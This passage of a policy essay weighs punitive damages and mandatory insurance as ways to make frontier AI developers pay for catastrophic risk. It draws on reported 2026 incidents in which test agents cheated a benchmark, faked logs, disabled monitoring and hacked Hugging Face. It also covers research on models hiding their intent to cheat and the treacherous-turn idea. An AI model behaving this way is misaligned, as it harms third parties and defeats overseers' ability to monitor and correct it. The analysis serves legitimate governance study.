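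The developer would also want to know which disasters count as uninsurable. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper, but told Filan that courts should start with a much lower figure and raise it for any developer that could buy more cover. Trout suggests that insurers could cover most or all of a $20 billion judgment. A developer that risked a $50 billion disaster would face punitive damages for that risk after a near miss if the threshold were $20 billion, but not if it were $1 trillion.

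Under wrongful death law in almost every state, relatives can sue for what they themselves lost, such as income and care, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. A quick and painless human extinction would leave no relatives and no hospital bills, so the damages Weil wants courts to impose in advance would strictly be zero. He doubts that a court that had accepted the rest of his argument would apply the law this way, but he would still like legislatures to amend it.

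### Trout's objections

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises Weil's proposal but also wants developers to pay for uninsurable risks. He would have a government programme charge them before they train a model.

Trout's legal objection is that Weil's proposal needs an unprecedented use of punitive damages, which may violate due process and would change all of tort law to deal with one industry. Weil concedes that judges would find it odd to change the rule only for AI, but he thinks the effect on other industries would be small, because the most dangerous ones, such as nuclear power, already have regulations that displace much of tort law. A statute limited to AI would fully answer the concern about changing all of tort law, so that concern counts mainly against leaving the change to judges.

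Trout also doubts that courts will find many injuries that correlate with uninsurable risks. Without such injuries, courts could not impose the charge Weil proposes, and Weil accepts that other policies would then be needed.

Trout's other two objections are that courts' estimates of the correlation would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that they would leave out much of the available information. Weil responded to this kind of criticism in his interview with Filan, arguing that a developer deciding whether to deploy a system responds to what it expects to pay, so errors do not matter much if juries' awards are too high about as often as they are too low.

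That would be true if the developer could always pay. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $150 billion, so the average is correct. A developer with $100 billion would pay either $10 billion or $100 billion, an average of $55 billion, so the variation removes almost a third of the deterrent. A constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages has a similar effect, since it cuts the highest awards and leaves the lowest ones alone. Punitive awards do vary a lot. In experiments, mock jurors who agree about how badly a company behaved choose very different sums, and discussing the case as a jury makes the sums larger and more variable.

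Trout's last objection is that punitive damages send developers a noisy signal about what to fix, and that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a near miss that would lead to a $2 billion award. A $40 million safety measure would reduce the chance to 7.5%, which saves $50 million on average, so the developer should buy it. Now suppose that a $50 million legal team, hired only if the near miss happens, could persuade a jury to cut the award to $1.5 billion. The developer then expects the safety measure to save only about $39 million, so it doesn't buy the measure.

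Lawyers weaken every kind of liability in this way, but Trout's point applies especially to Weil's punitive damages because so much of the award depends on numbers that nobody can check. A defence lawyer can dispute almost every part of an estimate of a catastrophe that did not happen, but little in a hospital bill.

### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person in the developer's position would have seen it when the developer decided to train or deploy the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests dividing the risk into possible routes to disaster. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following each route and the chance that it would do so if it could. For example, if the system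 had a 20% chance of being able to disable a national power grid, and a 1% chance of doing so if it was able, the combined chance would be 0.2%. Multiplying that by $1 trillion of damage gives Weil's figure of $2 billion.

Weil calls the sum of the estimates for the routes a lower bound, because the testers will not have thought of every route. The sum is a lower bound only if the estimate for each route is not too high. The testers would also look for more general warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and a tendency to seek power.

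Testing can show fairly well what a system can do, but it is much harder to show how often the system would do something terrible, because the rates that matter are so low. If testers run a system 1,000 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, under conditions that matched real use. For a $1 trillion catastrophe that the system could cause, a rate of 0.3% means an expected loss of $3 billion per run, and a rate of one in a million means $1 million.

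Each side would hire experts to fill this gap. Suppose the victims' expert puts the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1% and the developer's expert puts it at one in a million. The expected loss is then either $10 billion or $1 million. Jurors would award about $5 billion if they took the ordinary average of the two sums, but only $100 million if they took the geometric mean. Weil says the jury should choose a figure within the range of estimates that a reasonable person could have reached, but if both experts are reasonable, that range includes everything from $1 million to $10 billion.

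Jurors would also know that the system had failed. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi have argued that hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more likely once it has happened, makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes that their research justifies changing the law. The bias might be weaker in Weil's cases, because the jurors would be estimating the risk of a catastrophe that never occurred. But a jury that has just heard how an AI system tricked sick people into taking a dangerous drug is unlikely to underestimate what else the system might have done. Weil's argument about harmless errors does not cover a bias in one direction.

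A jury's main advantage over a regulator is that it has a failed system to study, but Weil's own rules limit that advantage. He says the jurors' estimate should not rise simply because the accident happened, since the developer did not know that it would. They may use the accident only as a clue to what the developer knew or should have known. For instance, if the trial system had lied in the company's own tests, its lies to the participants would show that those results deserved more attention. If nothing in the tests pointed to deception, the jury would have much the same evidence as a regulator would have had before deployment.

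The jury's task would be easier if someone had estimated the risk before the accident. Filan suggested that developers might have to submit their models to an outside organisation, whose warning about a model would be evidence of how dangerous it had looked at the time. The developer's files might also contain an estimate, but a developer that expected a jury to multiply the figure by $1 trillion would have a good reason not to write one down.

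## Whether near misses are a good guide to catastrophe

Hanson and Weil both want developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. They calculate the amount differently, but both proposals depend on the same four claims about near misses.

| Claim | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Near misses are much more likely than the catastrophe | Developers don't expect to pay for anything before the catastrophe, and nobody can collect after it |
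| They do harm that somebody can sue over | There is a warning but no lawsuit |
| A court can recognise them as near misses | The developer pays only for the small harm it did |
| The precautions that prevent them also prevent the catastrophe | The developer spends money on safety and the large risk stays the same |

The first claim must be true, and developers must also believe it, because they decide how careful to be before anything has happened. A company that expects a near miss has a reason to prevent it, even if one never occurs.

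When Hanson and Weil made their proposals, there was little evidence about whether near misses are a good guide to catastrophe. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' computers during tests, and those incidents allow at least a rough check.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents got round this by leaving messages on a shared internal service, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The investigators, two from METR and one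 from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. No figure for Hugging Face's losses seems to be public. Most of the cost was probably staff time and extra security, a pure economic loss that a negligence claim would seldom recover.

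OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test that was misusing the same service, and they decided to let it continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out a few days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned they had already been cancelled (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

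Hugging Face has said it doesn't want to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help researchers build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs (2026) wrote *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue told CNN that his company of about 200 employees had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on the interview.

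On 29 September, a public interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, asking a California court to forbid further break-ins (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST says it was harmed because it had to spend time explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It doesn't claim that the agents hacked it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

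California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a court order, any profits from the practices he complains about, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI companies. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the two companies' penalties would total $3.5 million. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

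After OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic carried out an internal review and reported the results. According to iXBT, Delangue cited this as a sign that OpenAI was not the only company with such problems. The only companies California's suit names as defendants are OpenAI's.

The Australian case is the hardest to price. OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to California's complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that one hacked government site contained health information. The incident was public by 28 September, when Florida's attorney general cited it in asking a court to restrain OpenAI. No lawsuit or payment in Australia has come to light. If an agent opened a patient's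 record and did nothing with it, the patient would have no injury or damaged property to sue over in an American negligence case, though privacy law might help her.

### How well the four claims fit

Small failures are evidently common. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. METR has documented 44 cases, across several developers, of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two counts may overlap, and many of the cases were probably minor. They still support the first claim for the kind of accident that today's agents cause, but they provide little evidence about disasters that would begin in another way.

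So far, the evidence has gone against the claim about lawsuits. Hugging Face had the best case but decided not to sue, and the group that did sue had to argue that explaining the attack was an injury. Weil can fairly reply that Hugging Face had little to gain under current law. If it could have won $2 billion in punitive damages, it would have found the resources to sue, or OpenAI would have paid a great deal to settle. Hanson can't give the same reply, because under his rule most of the extra money would go to the public and Hugging Face would recover little more than its losses.

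It is less clear whether a court would recognise the attack as a near miss. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote that. But Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. A jury that agreed with them might see the incident as ordinary carelessness with a network rather than evidence that a catastrophe was likely.

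Hanson's eight conditions give a more structured answer.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | Not supported | The agents pooled their discoveries, but none is reported to have altered its own model |
| Agentic | Supported | They planned and carried out an attack over several days without human direction |
| Wide scope of tasks | Disputed | The test covered only hacking, but the agents also organised teams and divided up work |
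| Intentional deception | Supported | They looked for ways to falsify their logs, and about 7% of the logs that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked commands |
| Negligent monitoring by the owner | Disputed | OpenAI missed earlier signs and had not turned on its main monitors, but the agents also used flaws that nobody knew about |
| Values changing greatly | Disputed | Some agents abandoned their own tasks to help the group, but the group was still trying to pass the test |
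| Fighting its owners for self-control | Disputed | Agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had wiped it, but are not reported to have resisted being switched off |
| Stealing property that its owner does not own | Supported | They copied Hugging Face's private code and used other people's credentials |

The break-in met somewhere between three and seven of the checklist's conditions. Even three would be enough for the checklist to identify it as a near miss. But if each condition doubled the damages, OpenAI would owe sixteen times as much for seven conditions as for three.

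A court can recognise a near miss only if somebody reports it, and developers' own staff usually see it first. OpenAI's staff saw part of the Hugging Face hack in May and again in June without realising how serious it was. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a developer's managers may never learn of a near miss, and it would then be even less likely to reach a court.

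Punitive damages would also make developers less willing to invite outside investigators in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand of the agents' logs. The logs were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions, but they say they knew their report might discourage developers from allowing similar investigations, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI faced mainly embarrassment at the time. If it had faced billions of dollars in damages, its lawyers might have advised against letting METR in, and would certainly have removed the phrase "warning shot" from the report.

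### Preventing the warning without preventing the disaster

The oil industry has already made the mistake that the fourth claim is about. Before 2005, BP tracked the rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, at its American refineries and took an improving rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. In March 2005 a tower at its Texas City refinery overfilled and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, later criticised BP for relying on the injury rate. The rate was a poor guide because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't stop a tower from overfilling. Investigators found much better warnings in eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same part of the refinery.

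Weil concedes that liability could have a similar effect on AI. A developer that pays heavily for near misses has a strong incentive to get rid of them, and it may do so without making a catastrophe much less likely.

The Hugging Face case shows how easily a company could prevent a near miss without making its models safer. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI had removed them, the attack might never have happened. The models would have been just as willing to break into another company's servers, but OpenAI would have been less likely to find out.

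Training can hide a problem in the same way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while penalising it whenever its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. A developer that saw only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was solved.

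Weil responds by proposing to put most of the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. He told Filan that the more the precautions overlap, "the more punitive damage we want to load onto those types of cases." At Texas City, this would have meant large punitive damages for anyone hurt by a release of vapour and hardly any for a worker who slipped on a wet floor, which would have given BP a financial reason to focus on preventing vapour releases.

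This answer works well when the developer is choosing which kind of accident to prevent, but less well when there are several ways to prevent the same accident. Weil would measure the overlap by looking at the most cost-effective precautions the developer could have taken. For the Hugging Face attack, the cheapest precaution might have been to remove the 198 tasks, which would have barely reduced catastrophic risk. Applied literally, Weil's test would then give Hugging Face almost no punitive damages for one of the most alarming AI incidents so far.

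Hugging Face's lawyers would point to other precautions, such as the monitoring system OpenAI now uses, which OpenAI says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system reads the agents' written reasoning and might also catch the early stages of something far worse, unless the agents had learned to keep their plans out of what they wrote. If Hugging Face's expert put the overlap at 0.8 and OpenAI's expert put it at 0.1, but they agreed about everything else, their estimates of the award would differ by a factor of eight.

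Another problem is that the formula compares each overlap with the average, so it only moves damages from one kind of accident to another. Suppose a developer's agents cause equal amounts of harm through break-ins and billing errors, with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula multiplies the damages for break-ins by 1.6 and those for billing errors by 0.4. The multipliers would be the same if the overlaps were 0.08 and 0.02, even though preventing either kind of accident would then do very little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil says punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the precautions overlap. To achieve that, he would have to reduce the total when every overlap is small, and the developer would then pay for only part of the risk.

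### When there is no warning to sue over

Nuclear power offers an unusually clear example of a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes someone realised what was wrong. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and asked for new instructions for operators. The company had not sent any by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This one stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

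The Davis-Besse accident happened before the meltdown at Three Mile Island. An expert recognised what it meant, and the instructions he wanted would probably have prevented the meltdown. But Davis-Besse had hurt no member of the public, so nobody outside the plant had grounds to sue. Neither Hanson's rule nor Weil's would have made Babcock & Wilcox pay anything before Three Mile Island. After the meltdown, American nuclear operators set up an institute to share reports of small failures, whether or not anyone had been injured.

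AI systems may also prove harder to learn from than reactors. A reactor valve sticks about as often whether or not anybody is watching, so a record of small failures helps in estimating the chance of large ones. But an AI system whose goals conflict with its owners' might behave well while it is weak, because they would correct it if it misbehaved, and turn on them only once it was strong enough to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

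Suppose such a system has a 5% chance of escaping for good if it tries today, and its developer will retrain it if it fails. In a year, when the developer has given it more access, its chance will be 90%, so it does better to wait. The developer therefore sees no near misses before the catastrophe, and an insurer that looks at the developer's record will see a safe customer.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less patient than this. They left tens of thousands of messages, got in one another's way and in some cases refused to take part. Systems that would lose their chance by waiting will probably keep providing warnings of this kind. An agent whose task ends tonight gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity next year, and a model that expects its developer to replace it in six months might attempt an escape even at poor odds. This is the best reason to expect at least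 some near misses. But developers will retrain or withdraw the systems they catch. The remaining systems will be either harmless or better at waiting, and it will be impossible to tell which from a clean record alone.

Some of the agents' behaviour also suggests that future attempts could be harder to detect. The agents tried to falsify their logs because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. Investigators of the attack had to rely on the same kind of logs.

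Human misuse can also come without a useful warning. A terrorist group that asks a model for help in making a pathogen may fail several times in a private laboratory. Nobody outside the group is hurt or knows about the failures, so nobody sues. If the next attempt succeeds, it could kill so many people that no developer could pay the damages.

In principle, Weil's damages cover these risks too, because the award after any near miss is based on all the uninsurable harm the developer should have expected. But removing 198 impossible tasks is a much surer way for a developer to save money than spending $100 million on detecting hidden motives. It would recover that $100 million only if it later had a near miss of some other kind and persuaded a jury that the research had made its system safer.

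Weil accepts that liability probably doesn't deter developers enough where near misses are unlikely, or where developers believe they are. He isn't sure any politically realistic policy would do much better. Licensing partly shares this problem, since a system that behaves well until it can win would also behave well in a regulator's tests. However, a regulator that distrusted the tests could still limit what the system was connected to, without waiting for someone to be hurt.

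## How mandatory insurance is meant to make developers safer

If the law required frontier developers to carry liability insurance, each developer would pay a premium every year for the risk its insurer believed it was running, whereas it owes damages for a near miss only if one happens. Even a developer with a clean record would have to pay, and an insurer that distrusted the record could charge more or refuse cover. Supporters expect insurers to act as private regulators, because an insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

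Trout and Weil have both proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance and would presumably gain business if insurance became compulsory.

### From the policy to the claim

The law would first set the minimum cover a developer must have, say $2 billion. The developer would then apply to an insurer, which would assess how likely the developer was to cause harm. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) suggests that insurers consider how much computing power went into training a model, how it performed in tests of its abilities and safety, and how widely the developer released it. The insurer could hire specialists to make this assessment or pay an outside testing organisation.

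The insurer would then set a premium and attach conditions. Insurers that cover hacking, for example, often require companies to use multi-factor authentication, which makes staff confirm a login in a second way. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

During the policy, the insurer would check that the developer was keeping to the conditions. Weil proposes that each policy last a year and cover the whole company, so that routine model updates would not need a new contract. The insurer would make a fresh assessment, and perhaps raise the premium, in response to a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or the discovery of abilities beyond those it had assessed. It would have to make this assessment before any weights were published, because a developer cannot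 take back downloaded copies.

If an accident led to a claim, the developer would usually pay the first part of what it owed, and the insurer would pay the rest, up to the policy's limit. The insurer could refuse to pay if the developer had broken the policy's terms.

The insurer pays only what the developer legally owes. In the warehouse case, that would probably include the $2 million of spoiled food but not the $3 million spent on investigation and security. After the Hugging Face hack, an insurer might have paid Hugging Face nothing, because Hugging Face decided not to sue. Insurers have little reason to prevent harm that nobody will claim for, so compulsory insurance would not close the gaps in liability law.

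### When a safety measure pays for itself

Suppose a developer must have $2 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the chance of a claim for the full amount at 3% a year. The expected claims are $60 million a year. The insurer doubles this to allow for its expenses, profit and the possibility that its estimate is too low, so the premium is $120 million, or 6% of the cover. (Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks might cost about 6% to 10% of the limit.) For $15 million a year, the developer could buy a monitoring system that would reduce the chance of a claim to 2%.

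| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $2 billion claim | 3% | 2% |
| Expected claims | $60 million | $40 million |
| Premium | $120 million | $80 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $15 million |
| Developer's total cost | $120 million | $95 million |

The developer saves $25 million a year by buying the system. If the developer had no insurance and only $500 million to lose, the system would reduce the developer's expected damages from $15 million to $10 million and wouldn't be worth buying.

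A developer that could pay $2 billion from its own funds would buy the system even without insurance, because the system would reduce its expected damages by $20 million. Compulsory insurance makes that developer safer only if something other than a lack of money is stopping it from taking care.

The insurer also has to be able to tell whether the monitoring works. If it cannot, it will charge $120 million either way, and the developer will save nothing by buying the system. Insurance would then make the richer company less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Requiring the developer to pay the first $200 million of any claim would help only a little, because the system would then save the developer $2 million a year on average.

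The insurer could instead refuse to cover any developer that lacked the system. It would not need to know exactly how much the system reduced the risk, but it would have to check that the developer had turned it on. OpenAI had not turned on its main monitors before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Weil expects insurers to charge extra when they cannot tell how dangerous a developer is. Suppose an insurer knows only that the chance of a claim is between 1% and 5%, and charges $200 million, as if it were 5%. If outside testers then show that the chance is 2%, the premium falls to $80 million, so the developer has a strong reason to let the testers in. That incentive could offset some of the fear of lawsuits that, according to Ramakrishnan, discourages developers from looking for dangers. A developer that suspects the true figure is 5% has nothing to gain from the tests, but if it refuses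 them, the insurer can infer that the risk is high.

### What Trout thinks insurers could correct

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a two-step test for whether insurance will reduce harm. The first step is to find out how far companies' existing incentives fall short of what they should be. If a company already has the right incentives, insurance can only weaken them. The second is to ask whether insurers will do enough to overcome the moral hazard their policies create. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if it brings companies closer to the right level of care than liability alone would.

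Trout thinks a shortage of assets is not the main problem at the largest AI developers. He guesses that if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, Sam Altman and Elon Musk would still run them much as they do now. He thinks insurers could also help with the other pressures on developers.

| Why a developer may take too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
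| It could not pay for all the harm | Charge for the harm in advance, up to the policy limit |
| Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results | Pay for research that reduces claims from all its customers |
| A rival may release a better model first | Require the same minimum safeguards from every developer it covers |
| One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation | Inspect the less careful companies on behalf of the others |
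| Founders are too confident that rare disasters won't happen | Employ people whose job is to plan for them |

Much of this works only if one insurer covers most of the industry. An insurer that covered only one AI developer would gain little from research that made other insurers' customers safer. If it demanded expensive safeguards, the developer could also move to a less demanding insurer.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. A developer already has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from inventing facts, because a more reliable chatbot sells better. But preventing an agent from attacking a third party's power grid will win it far fewer customers.

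Research on pollution insurance fits this argument. According to the studies Trout cites, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made matters worse and at best helped slightly, while insurance against serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, tended to reduce harm. One likely reason is that insurers study large policies more carefully. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

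Research on drivers shows that the effect of insurance on safety depends heavily on what the insurer can observe. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. In a later American study, drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts became 30% safer. But those drivers had volunteered and tended to be safer than average already. A reckless AI developer that accepted monitoring only because the law required it might respond differently.

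### When lawyers are cheaper than safety

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents, but also by helping its customers avoid liability for them. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. For example, an insurer might advise a developer to keep fewer records, or to adopt a safeguard that would impress a jury but do little to prevent accidents.

A negligence standard could make this problem worse. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might prefer the industry's standards to stay low, because if it paid for research that produced a much better safeguard, all its customers could be negligent until they installed it.

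Trout therefore thinks that strict liability works better with insurance than negligence does, because under strict liability the developer and its insurer pay for the harm whatever the rest of the industry does. This complicates Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, which may give a developer with too few assets a better incentive than strict liability does but may give its insurer a worse one.

### A narrow mandate and an insurer that developers own

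Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Mandate Trout would avoid | Mandate Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
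| Exclusions | Insurers can write in many | Insurers cannot exclude the catastrophes the law names |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Financially strong insurers that no single developer owns |

The requirement in the last row would rule out pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If a developer paid its captive a premium of $120 million, the money would stay within the same group of companies, and so would the loss after an accident. The captive would have no other developers to learn from and could hardly refuse an order from its owner. Trout thinks allowing captives would lose most of the mandate's benefit.

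Few ordinary insurers would sell this much cover, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by Trout and AIUC's two co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, describes an early example. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's crowded wooden houses often burned down. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. If the AI developers would not form one, Trout would have the government force insurance companies to provide the cover together, probably at a higher price.

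The members of a mutual have a good reason to watch each other. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and a 3% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The group's expected claims are $300 million a year, so one accident would equal almost seven years of expected claims, and the other four members would have to pay much of it. Members would also understand the risks better than an ordinary insurer, and Trout suggests that they could lend the mutual engineers.

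A mutual would be much less useful against a mistake that all its members shared. If all five developers wrongly believed that a new kind of model was safe, the engineers they lent it would probably believe so too. Yet overconfidence is one of the problems the insurer is supposed to correct. Trout answers doubts about its independence by saying that no single company would control the board. That would help if one developer were reckless, but not if they all were.

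The insurer would also have considerable power over who could build frontier AI. If insurance is compulsory and only one company sells it, a developer that cannot get a policy must stop work, just as it would if an agency denied it a licence. If the insurer is a mutual, the developer's competitors would help make that decision. Trout argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that American law would not let the mutual exclude a developer arbitrarily. The mutual could presumably still charge a very high premium to a developer it distrusted.

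Trout does not want AI development to halt for lack of insurance, an outcome he calls a "pyrrhic victory". Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. These views are compatible as long as the premium reflects the risk. If the insurer is guessing, nobody can tell whether a high premium has stopped a dangerous project or a useful one.

### What Weil would leave to government

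Weil's proposal of July 2026 responds to plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would certify developers under a government licence. He mainly objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. He would have insurers assess developers instead, because an insurer would lose money if it wrongly judged a developer to be safe. The developer would remain fully liable for any harm, whereas some IVO plans would protect certified developers from lawsuits.

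The government would decide how much cover developers needed in different circumstances, and check that insurers could pay claims and followed the normal rules of conduct. Weil says that officials could do this without judging which AI models are safe, which is true of checking an insurer's finances but less true of setting the minimum cover. If a developer needs $10 billion of cover for a model that could help someone design a pathogen and $100 million for an ordinary chatbot, somebody has to decide which kind of model it has built. The law could require the same amount from every large developer, but this would be too low for some and too high for others.

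Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer would pay at most $10 billion, so the disaster adds only $1 million a year to its expected claims. The insurer therefore has the same weak incentive to prevent the disaster as a judgment-proof developer.

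For these risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones. He would also keep "targeted public oversight" of any risks the premium did not reflect. The government would therefore still need experts who could judge the most dangerous models, probably the hardest expertise for it to acquire. Weil's plan would spare it mainly from assessing the smaller risks.

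He also argues that the precautions insurers would demand against ordinary claims are largely the ones that reduce the chance of a catastrophe. He mentions better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, and points out that the Hugging Face hack involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. Weil's punitive damages rely on a similar overlap, and the same doubt applies. Removing the 198 impossible tasks might have been the cheapest way to prevent that particular attack. But an insurer covers every accident a developer might cause during the year, and the next one might have nothing to do with those tasks, so the insurer would probably want better containment as well.

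### Light bulbs, boilers and cars

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout reports, they argued that an insurer has to do much of what a safety agency does, including estimating harm and deciding which precautions are worthwhile. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. If it makes its customers safer, it can also lower its prices and attract more customers.

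Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, as proof that private certifiers can be trusted. Weil replies that it grew out of a testing bureau that fire insurers backed in 1894, when electrical wiring was new and caused fires. The insurers needed honest results because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones a fault would injure, so they want to see the laboratory's mark. By contrast, a company whose network an AI agent attacks may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.

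Insurers helped make steam boilers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. An inspector could look for corrosion or a faulty valve, and there were enough boilers for engineers to learn which defects caused explosions. But there are few AI developers, and nobody can see a harmful tendency in a model's weights the way an inspector can see rust.

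In 1959, American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and his co-authors say that the institute's work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It probably did, but the institute did not exist for more than half of that century, and roads, traffic laws and medical care also improved, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to insurers.

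In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that successes of this kind are less common than supporters suggest. One of their main reasons, which Trout relays, is that if an insurer spends money to make its customers safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. But Abraham and Schwarcz agree that insurers specialising in one industry, the kind Trout wants for AI, can be quite good at reducing losses.

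### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and other computer failures, is a closer comparison. The technology changes quickly, victims often keep incidents secret, and an outsider can't easily tell how well a company has protected itself. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers have done little in more than two decades to make their customers safer, and they expect AI insurers to find it even harder.

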